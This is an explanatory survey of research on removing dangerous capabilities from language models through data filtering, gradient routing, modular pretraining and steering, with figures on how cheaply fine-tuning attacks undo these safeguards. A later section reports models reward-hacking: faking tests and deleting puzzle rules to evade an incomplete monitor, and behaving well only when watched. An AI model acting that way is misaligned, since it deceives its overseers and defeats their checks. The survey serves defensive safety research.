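Dangerous knowledge can appear in small parts of otherwise harmless documents. For example, an article about growing vegetables indoors may contain one sentence about the infections that vegetables can carry. A document filter must either keep that sentence or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove only the tokens that contain the dangerous knowledge.

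The researchers lacked the compute to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as the domain to forget and nearby subjects such as biology as the domain to retain. To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder on an existing model and identified about 600 features that respond to medical content. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels, because running the autoencoder over the whole training set would have taken too much compute.

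They compared two ways of using the labels. In *loss masking*, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. If mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, and pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the token at position t, training minimises

L = −Σ mₜ ln pₜ

so a medical token adds nothing to the loss. The model still sees these tokens as context for later ones, and may learn something about them that way. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. This closes the gap but leaves holes in the sentences.

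Token filtering damaged the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did, for the same damage to its medical ability. Rathi and Radford measure the strength of filtering as a *compute slowdown*, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering.

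Suppose training the model costs $7,000. With token removal, it predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model that cost $1 to train. With document filtering, it matches an unfiltered model that cost about $230.

The compute ratio can also be expressed as a difference in model size. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more data, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A factor of 30 in compute is then a factor of about 5.5 in size, and the document-filtered model is about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one with 330 million parameters. A factor of 7,000 corresponds to a model with about 21 million parameters. The smallest model in their main series had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the measured points and is better read as "thousands" than as a precise number.

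Filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop in performance outside biology and medicine. When they answered in their own words, they used medical terms but almost always incorrectly. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

The slowdown measures how much the model failed to learn in pretraining, and an attacker's task is much smaller. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. The figure for document filtering is far below the advantage of more than ten times in *Deep Ignorance*. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap. Rathi and Radford stop fine-tuning when the model predicts medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does, and a model can make some of that progress by learning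 the papers' style without the facts.

### When the filter makes mistakes

Every filter depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's decisions, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a cut-off that removes nearly everything suspicious. Large models can then relearn much of the retain domain from the remaining data, though the stricter filters lowered performance in every area.

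Anthropic has tested filtering on its own models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored most of them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored highest at 0.96, followed by a much smaller fine-tuned model at 0.94.

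Claude was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers used the small model, either alone or with Claude checking the documents it flagged. Adding Claude made the filter worse, and models pretrained on the doubly checked data had slightly more knowledge of the weapons than models pretrained on unfiltered data. The classification scores probably didn't predict this because other language models had written the documents used to score the classifiers, and real web pages look different. Developers therefore need to pretrain models on the filtered data to measure a filter's effect, rather than choose one by its classification score alone.

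When Chen and colleagues filtered the training data with the small classifier alone, the model's accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the margin over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 points. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose. The effect on weapons knowledge is real but modest, though a large effect would be hard to see in a model that was barely better than guessing to begin with. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

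### Resistant in steps, cheap in money

Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps is less of an obstacle than it sounds. It uses 300 million tokens, less than 0.06 per cent of the text on which the *Deep Ignorance* models trained, and renting the chips to process them costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the price of one such run at about 50 dollars.

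Their own experiments use models trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a *protein language model* learns to fill in hidden amino acids much as a text model learns to predict words. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Because the same ability might help someone design a dangerous virus, some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data.

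Maiwald and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins impaired predictions about them more in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered models at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. The filter was therefore effective and selective, although a single family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of the impairment.

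The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance. The 3-billion-parameter model needed the most compute, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). At 4 dollars an hour for a leading chip, that costs 47 to 79 dollars. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining the same model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, so undoing the filter took less than half a per cent of the compute used for pretraining.

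These figures don't include the effort of obtaining training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the bottleneck to be good training material, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make, even though they contain only a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This difficulty offers little protection for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Filtering therefore protects best when the removed knowledge is also hard to find elsewhere, and controlling access to the data may matter as much as filtering it.

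Some researchers try to make the missing knowledge harder to restore by using the removed documents during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and then, after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, took one step in the opposite direction on some of them to make the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

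| Safeguard | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, recovery took 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone, and suppression reduced general ability only a little. The settings for token filtering and suppression changed slightly at that size. The experiment also supports Rathi and Radford's claim that token filtering is harder to undo than document filtering, though the advantage here is only about twofold. On medical questions, as opposed to medical papers, the model with suppression was no better protected after the longest attacks than the one with token filtering.

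Two million tokens is perhaps 20 books' worth of text, and at the prices in the protein study, processing it with a model of this size would cost a few cents. Even a twentyfold improvement in tamper resistance can therefore leave an attack that almost anyone could afford. O'Brien himself has warned companies against treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models, and he expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

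### Does filtering get stronger with scale?

Rathi and Radford find that filtering lowers performance on the forget domain more in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues agree. They disagree about how much fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining, is needed to undo the filter. Rathi and Radford find that this share falls as models grow, while Maiwald and colleagues find that it rises.

Part of the disagreement may come from measuring the tokens a model needs to recover as a share of its pretraining data. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. If a model ten times larger needs three times as many tokens to recover, its share is 30 per cent of the smaller model's when pretraining data also grew tenfold, but three times the smaller model's when pretraining data stayed the same.

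That cannot be the whole explanation, because Glarou and Jaggi also gave larger models more data, and for document filtering the number of tokens needed did not rise (top row of the table). In the protein models it clearly rose between 150 and 650 million parameters. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that larger models do learn faster from each token, but that filtering leaves them with a larger gap to close. The evidence for a further rise between 650 million and 3 billion parameters is weaker. The larger model needed more compute, but it also uses about four times as much per token, so the two ranges for the number of tokens overlap. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

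In either case, the attack costs more on a larger model because each token costs more to process. If the number of tokens stayed constant, an attack that costs $50 on a model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost about $5,000 on one with 690 billion. That price would deter a casual attacker but not a determined group.

All these models are small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses or that the model finds with a search tool. They add that such a model would have to reason at length about a subject it barely knows, which would give automated monitors more text in which to detect the attempt.

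### Must a model know harm in order to refuse it?

A common objection to filtering is that a model cannot recognise and refuse harmful requests about a subject missing from its training data. Studies of toxic language, such as insults and slurs, support this objection. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports that removing toxic text from pretraining makes models less toxic but also worse at identifying toxicity. Toxicity filters also tend to remove text that is written in minority dialects or mentions minority groups.

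*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tests adding toxic text to the pretraining data on purpose. When text from the forum 4chan made up 10 per cent of the data, a model's toxicity score rose from 41.4 to 49.5. But the model also became easier to correct. Gently steering its activations away from toxicity lowered the score to 16.3, and both steering and prompting worked better on it than on a model trained on clean data. The benefit shrank when the share of toxic text exceeded 10 per cent.

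*Safety Pretraining* (2025) keeps the harmful subject matter but changes its form. It turns web pages that a classifier rates as clearly harmful into conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and the assistant declines and explains why. The model learns what such requests look like and how to respond to them. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models from this project and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

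Rathi and Radford tested the objection on medicine and got a different result. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then gave them new questions of both kinds. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

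Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model can recognise unfamiliar words without understanding them, so it can refuse medical questions by declining whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic language is harder because it mostly combines ordinary words in nasty ways, and the model has to understand the combination. As this explanation predicts, they found that probes on the filtered models separated medicine from other subjects well but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer therefore could not rely on filtering to get a model to discuss one medical topic and refuse another.

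O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar line between knowledge and traits such as toxicity. Precise facts about a pathogen come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Rudeness needs no special facts, and a model can pick it up almost anywhere. This fits the results so far, but it is a hypothesis that they formed after seeing them. The objection therefore carries weight for traits and much less for technical knowledge, with the reservation that document filtering, the cruder and more established method, failed the refusal test. (Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers on how AI systems could deceive their overseers, which would aim at a trait as well as a skill.)

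### Filters in use, and skills they cannot reach

The developers of many released models have filtered their training data to some extent. Maiwald and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples among text models. Among biological models, Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. OpenAI says it filtered the data for gpt-oss, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It has also hinted at filtering for GPT-4o, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

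Outsiders can seldom tell what these filters achieve. O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly because of competition and worries about copyright. Filtering matters more for open biological models, because it is often their main safeguard. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, note that anyone can download and modify Evo 2. Maiwald and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some of its worrying abilities, though nobody knows how capable an unfiltered version would have been.

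Hacking knowledge is much harder to remove from training data than knowledge of virology. Bengio and colleagues use programming as their example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, since the coding skill that customers pay for also helps an attacker. Removing tutorials on breaking into computers would not be enough, because finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding how the program works, and a model learns that from ordinary code. Programmers also need to recognise flaws to fix them. A developer therefore cannot remove a small set of documents and be left with a model that programs well but cannot hack.

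Rathi and Radford acknowledge the general form of this problem. Their classifier identifies text about a subject as a proxy for text that makes a model better at a dangerous task, and some text that has this effect may look innocent. Anthropic has raised the possibility that some dual-use skills are so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

Where filtering works, it also deprives legitimate users of the removed knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company with private weights could avoid this by releasing a filtered model to the public and training the missing material back into a second version for trusted users. The company would then have to train, test and maintain two models. Gradient routing is meant to avoid this extra work by storing the sensitive skill in a removable part of a single model.

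## Confining a capability to parts that can be removed

Gradient routing lets a model learn from dangerous documents but restricts which parameters they can change. The developer deletes those parameters to make a public version and can keep the full model for trusted users. The method may also help with dangerous text that a filter misses, because such text tends to change the removable parameters too.

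### Choosing which parameters an example can change

In ordinary training, any example can change any parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the gradient by a *mask* that depends on the type of example. In simplified form, the update for a parameter θᵢ on an example x becomes

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η × mᵢ(x) × ∂L/∂θᵢ

where ∂L/∂θᵢ is that parameter's entry in the gradient and mᵢ(x) is the mask. If the mask is 1, the parameter learns as usual. If it is 0, the example leaves the parameter alone. The model still uses all its parameters to make its prediction, because the mask affects only the update.

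Suppose a model's skill at virology is k + r, where k is in the part the developer will keep and r is in the part to be deleted. Both start at 0, and training on virology text pushes their sum towards 1, which is full skill. Without a mask, k and r receive the same gradient and each reaches 0.5, so deleting r leaves half the skill. With routing, virology text has a mask of 0 for the kept part and 1 for the removable part, so r reaches 1 while k stays at 0, and deleting r removes the whole skill. Ordinary text can have the opposite masks, so that the model's other skills develop in the kept part.

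Cloud and colleagues call their procedure "Expand, Route, Ablate". They add new neurons to some layers (expand), then train the model from scratch with masks (route). On chosen tokens in the dangerous text, the masks make the original neurons in those layers learn little, or even shift in the direction that worsens the prediction. Ordinary text still updates the whole model. After training, the researchers delete the new neurons (ablate) and fine-tune briefly on harmless text to repair the damage from the deletion.

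The researchers tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The fifth of the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland stood in for dangerous text. When all of these stories were labelled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining, and routing did no better than the unlearning method RMU once the researchers corrected for the general damage routing caused. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the capability than filtering did, and retraining restored less of it. However, the more data they routed, the worse the model became at predicting ordinary stories.

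In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the removable neurons at first raised the loss by 1.94 nats on ordinary web text and 1.69 on specialist biology text. A short round of fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the general damage. The researchers then retrained the model on two biology documents, which is a very weak attack. Its loss afterwards was still 0.18 nats above the original on biology text and 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation hardly changed the biology figure, so the deletion had affected more than those words.

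### Why unlabelled text may end up in the right place

In the example with k and r, suppose labelled text has brought r to 0.9, and the rest of the virology text is unlabelled and can change both parts. Only 0.1 of the skill is still missing, so k and r gain 0.05 each, and deleting r leaves 5 per cent of the skill. If a filter had removed only the labelled text, the model could still have learned the entire skill from the rest.

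Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. Once the removable parameters have become good at a subject, they also help predict unlabelled text about it, which reduces the error on that text and leaves less for the other parameters to learn. Absorption happens only if the removable parameters are active while the model reads unlabelled text. In the story experiment, an older design that used separate networks for the two kinds of story showed no absorption.

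Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much unlabelled knowledge leaks into the kept parameters. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled material had leaked. The leaked share fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Unlabelled Spanish text also produced larger updates in the removable parameters than in the kept ones, relative to their size, which supports the explanation.

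In this test, the unlabelled text was the same kind of Spanish as the labelled text. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular types of document, perhaps a whole subtopic, and the removable parameters may be less useful for predicting those. Cloud and colleagues found some evidence that absorption extends beyond the labelled material. When they routed only the token "California" to one position in a model's activations, that position also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

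### Selective Gradient Masking against filtering

Shilov and colleagues call their version of gradient routing Selective Gradient Masking. The original method blocks gradients as they pass back through the network, which disturbs the updates of other parameters and still lets some dangerous text change the kept part. For dangerous text, the new version calculates the whole gradient and then sets the entries for the kept parameters to zero. The model trains on clearly harmless text with the removable parameters switched off, so it learns to work without them. Text that may or may not be dangerous can update all the parameters.

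In the main test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and then removed its knowledge of biology. The removable part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of 4,096 other units. They compared this method with a weak filter, which removed only articles classified as biology, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to do equally well. A figure of 95 per cent means the model is no better than an ordinary one trained with 5 per cent of the compute, and a negative figure means it is better than an ordinary one trained with the same compute.

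| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology and did less harm to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. Many articles about medicine contain some biology, and the masked model apparently learned the medicine from them while storing much of the biology in the removable parameters. In general knowledge, the masked model was slightly worse than the ordinary model, while the filtered models did better than it because they used the time saved to train on other articles.

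The researchers then fine-tuned the models on an equal mix of biology and other text until they predicted biology text as well as the ordinary model. This took 13 million biology tokens after RMU, 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after either the strict filter or masking. The training set contained about 137 million biology tokens, so an attacker would have to teach the masked model most of the subject again. For a model this small, the compute would still cost only about a dollar at the chip prices in the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues.

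The masked model resisted retraining partly because it was weaker in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at a similar level of general knowledge, the masked model was about as hard to retrain as the weakly filtered one. Its biology knowledge also returned faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of it only superficially. The researchers expect the masked model to share the filtered models' weakness to dangerous text supplied in the prompt.

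### Several removable subjects in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, confine several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, gives every layer of a large shared network a small module for each sensitive subject. Virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but updates the shared parameters only some of the time (half the time in their main experiment). During some of the training on ordinary text, they also switch on a random module, so that the shared part learns to work with or without it.

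Roland and colleagues trained a modular model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion ordinary tokens and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one with none of these subjects and four with one subject each. With the right modules switched on or off, the modular model performed about as well as each of the five. It also resisted fine-tuning on half a million tokens about as well as they did. Roland and colleagues note that this amount of fine-tuning represents an attacker with limited means, and that more training should restore part of the knowledge.

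GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. With the sensitive subjects removed, the modular model predicted text about them as well as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for the filtered models. Even 60 per cent seems high for a model that is supposed to lack the subject. Roland and colleagues suspect that most of what a small model learns about such text is general language, which it can pick up from any text. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a dangerous skill has gone.

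Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones on the removed subjects as size increased, and GRAM showed nearly the same gap. The researchers trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM's score on the subject it was meant to keep was oddly high. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

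### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods have to start before pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with models that already have the dangerous knowledge. It uses *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a *router* picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight at a time.

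Their method, REX, finds the eight experts in each layer that the model uses much more for dangerous text than for ordinary text. It copies them and weakens the originals. In further training, dangerous text can change only the copies, while ordinary text trains the originals with the copies switched off. The router also learns to send dangerous text to the copies. The researchers then delete the copies and apply a light round of RMU to the remaining model. Putting the copies back gives a full version for authorised users.

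They tried this on three models, measuring dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Model | Original | Full version | Copies deleted | Fine-tuned, then copies deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% | 41.3% |

Deleting the copies lowered Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 80.1 to 77.2 per cent. Across the three models, most of the drop from the original MMLU scores was in biology and health. The method also worked on hacking questions, but removing hacking knowledge from Gemma 4 cut its score on school mathematics from 63.1 to 53.6 per cent.

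In Intern-S2, deleting the copies lowered the WMDP-Bio score only from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6. Deleting the same number of ordinary experts at random hardly changed the score, so the copies did contain some of the knowledge. But much of it had stayed in the rest of the model, where RMU seems to disrupt knowledge more than erase it.

The last column of the table is also weaker evidence of tamper resistance than it looks. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the full version on 250 million tokens of general instructions before deleting the copies, so the copies could absorb any dangerous knowledge that came back. A Qwen3.5 model protected only by RMU had no copies to delete, and the same fine-tuning raised its score from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent. The comparison is relevant to a company that wants to keep training its own model before release. Someone who downloads the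 public version will fine-tune it without the copies, and may use biology texts, which the researchers left out.

### Confining bad behaviour in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training examples, so the developer cannot sort them beforehand. The developer can instead use a *monitor*, an automatic check that flags bad attempts, and penalise those attempts. But monitors make mistakes, and a model may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses.

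Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to play a simple grid game in which it was supposed to go to one kind of square and avoid another. When trained with penalties, the network avoided the bad squares if its input indicated that the supervisor would see the result, but headed for nearby bad squares if its input indicated that the supervisor would not. When supervision was rare, they got better results by routing the updates for the two behaviours to separate parts of the network and then deleting one part.

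*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its method, GRAFT, adds two *adapters*, small sets of new neurons, to a model whose other parameters stay fixed. When the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the "forget" adapter; otherwise it updates both. The reward is the same whether or not the monitor flags an attempt, so the model gets no extra reward for hiding its cheating. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter. Because the other adapter will then have to work alone, they also train it by itself on separate tasks that have no loopholes.

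In the main test, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code. It had to return both its solution and the program that tests it, and it earned the reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by returning a test that accepts anything, by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor could detect only the first kind of cheating.

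Penalising flagged attempts stopped the model from writing fake tests, but it deleted the rule in about 26 per cent of its attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model honest. With GRAFT, the full model wrote fake tests in up to 38 per cent of attempts, but deleting the forget adapter reduced cheating of all kinds almost to zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training. When the researchers let every attempt change both adapters and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time. The monitor's labels therefore helped, even though they were incomplete.

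This test doesn't show that the forget adapter absorbs undetected cheating, because the undetected kinds never became common under GRAFT. The model could earn its reward with fake tests, so training put little pressure on it to find subtler methods. Six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model are more informative. In one of them, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor did not recognise "indeed". Penalties taught the model to use "indeed" all the time. GRAFT avoided this kind of outcome in all six tasks, but in these tasks the researchers also used penalties when training the kept adapter alone, so the monitor affected part of the reward.

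They also tried a version without reinforcement learning, in which Qwen3-32B imitated recorded coding sessions that included cheating. After they deleted the forget adapter, the model never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it to, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered sessions.

GRAFT removes a trait and leaves the capability largely intact. The 8-billion-parameter model already cheated in 4.7 per cent of attempts before reinforcement learning began, and deleting an adapter cannot remove abilities already stored in the fixed parameters. The model could presumably still write a fake test if a user asked for one. Resistance to fine-tuning matters less here than whether the model behaves well by default and still does its job. *Inoculation prompting*, which gives the model an instruction during training and withdraws it afterwards, has the same aim. It left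 more cheating than GRAFT in the main puzzle test but did equally well when only half of the prompts allowed cheating.

### Making a released model slow to learn

Deleting a capability does not stop someone from teaching it to the model again. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to prepare a model before release so that it learns a forbidden subject poorly, even one it never knew.

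The method relies on the functions that most neurons apply to their inputs, which let positive inputs through but reduce strongly negative ones to almost zero. A small change in a strongly negative input barely affects the output, so the function's slope there is close to zero. The gradient for the parameters that feed the neuron is multiplied by that slope. If the slope falls from 1 to 0.001, that example changes those parameters a thousand times less.

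To choose the neurons, the researchers fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on sample text about the forbidden subject and note which neurons' inputs rise. They then train the original model so that text about that subject drives those inputs far below zero, while the model handles ordinary text as before. They call this *gradient sealing*.

They first tested whether ordinary unlearning stops a model from later learning more about the suppressed subject, and found that it did not. The test used Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, and facts about 20 authors that it had not been trained on. They applied unlearning with four facts about each author, then fine-tuned the model on eight others. Fine-tuning raised a measure of how readily the model reproduced those eight from 0.03 to 0.26 when the unlearning method was RMU, and from 0.11 to 0.33 when it was NPO.

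The neurons that changed most in the disposable copy also tended to change most in the later fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.62, so the copy helped to predict where learning would happen. But when the researchers blocked all learning through the top 10 per cent of neurons, the model still learned about three-quarters as much as before, evidently by other routes. The researchers also applied the block during the fine-tuning itself, which an attacker would not allow, so the finished method has to build the obstacle into the weights.

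Li and colleagues report that sealed models from several families resisted new learning better than models treated with ordinary unlearning. It is less clear how well they would resist an attacker who understands the defence. An attacker with the weights could look for neurons whose inputs fall far below zero on forbidden text and try to raise those inputs again.

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) blocks the gradients with a fixed gate after the model's last layer. Every term in the gate's gradient contains the product hW, where h stands for the activations and W is a fixed matrix. The researchers choose W so that hW is close to zero for known harmful examples, which means training on those examples barely changes the earlier layers. Another component restores the model's normal output. In six combinations of model and dataset, harmful fine-tuning left the rate of successful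 attacks close to its level before release.

However, the defence assumes that the attacker cannot remove or replace the gate, so it does not suit an ordinary open release, where anyone can edit the model. Huang and colleagues also consider only attackers with modest resources, such as one powerful chip and about 100 harmful examples.

### Choosing between these methods and filtering

A developer that wants only a public version has good reason to prefer filtering, because it wastes no training on material that the developer will later delete. In the Wikipedia test, the filtered models also had better general knowledge than the masked one. Routing is more attractive if the labels are poor or the developer wants several versions. Roland and colleagues compared five versions, which took five training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM. GRAM added at most a tenth to the active parameters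 in the affected part of each layer. A developer can switch on its four modules in any of 16 combinations, and having several on together did not lower performance.

A developer can get several versions more simply by training one model on filtered data and then training a separate adapter on each sensitive subject. Roland and colleagues found that this worked about as well as GRAM when all the data had labels, although the adapters interfered with one another when more than one was on. The sensitive text made up only 1 per cent of their data, which suits small adapters. A subject that takes much more text to learn might not fit in one.

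Masking and GRAM held up about as well as filtering against an outsider who has only the public version, though further training can eventually undo any of the three. Routing carries an added risk of theft because the developer keeps a file that restores the capability at once. It therefore has to guard the full model during training and testing, and for as long as it keeps a copy. A developer that filters has no copy of the missing capability to steal unless it trains one.

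Offering vetted users a fuller model also requires a compromise. In the settings that removed biology best, Shilov and colleagues' full model was poor at biology even before the deletion, no better than an ordinary model trained with 15 per cent of the compute. Looser masking raised that figure to 70 per cent, but the public version then kept more biology knowledge, matching an ordinary model trained with 12 per cent of the compute instead of 1 per cent. Gradient sealing would hinder legitimate researchers who want to fine-tune an open model on virology, just as it hinders attackers.

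## Training so that a harmful trait does not form

A developer may want to train a model on data that teaches both a useful skill and a harmful trait. For example, programs that solve a task may contain security flaws, and a tutor's answers may flatter the student. Filtering out such examples would lose the useful part. The developer can instead keep the data and change the training conditions so that the model learns the skill without acquiring the trait. Two of the best-known methods deliberately bring out the trait during training.

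### Supplying the trait during training

*Preventative steering* comes from Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who also developed persona vectors. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe the procedure and compare it with several other defences. The developer first computes the persona vector e for a trait such as "evil". At every step of fine-tuning, the training program then adds a multiple of that vector to the model's activations at a chosen layer:

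h̃ = h + α × e

Here h stands for the original activations and α for the strength of the steering. When training ends, the developer stops adding the vector.

Training lowers the loss on bad examples, and one way to do this is to change the weights so that they shift the activations in the evil direction. If the training program already adds that shift, changing the weights this way does little more to lower the loss. Suppose a model starts at 0 on the evil direction and a dataset pushes its activations towards 5. In ordinary training, the weights change until they produce the 5, and the finished model keeps it. If the program adds 5 throughout training, the weights can stay as they are, and the model returns to 0 when the addition stops. If the program adds 7, the weights have to produce −2 to compensate. The effect is less exact in real training, because one direction captures only part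 of what a model learns from a bad dataset.

In their original experiments, Chen's group suppressed bad traits while training models on datasets that would normally cause them, with little loss of general knowledge as measured by MMLU. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, by the same researchers, applies the method to a more ordinary problem. Teaching a model new facts may also make it *hallucinate*, or state things it has no basis for. A model can't tell a new fact from an invention if it has seen neither before, so training on new facts may teach it to make unsupported statements in general.

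The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 facts more recent than its training data. Its accuracy on those facts rose from 6 to 93 per cent. They then tried two ways of bringing hallucination back to its original level. When they steered the finished model away from hallucination as it answered, accuracy on the new facts fell to 37 per cent and general knowledge also declined. With preventative steering, accuracy was 79 per cent and general knowledge hardly changed.

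Preventative steering during training on medical data that did not cause any of the traits barely affected MMLU scores, and it reduced sycophancy and hallucination to near zero. A developer who only suspects that a dataset is harmful could therefore steer as a precaution, if these results hold for larger models and for abilities that multiple-choice questions don't measure.

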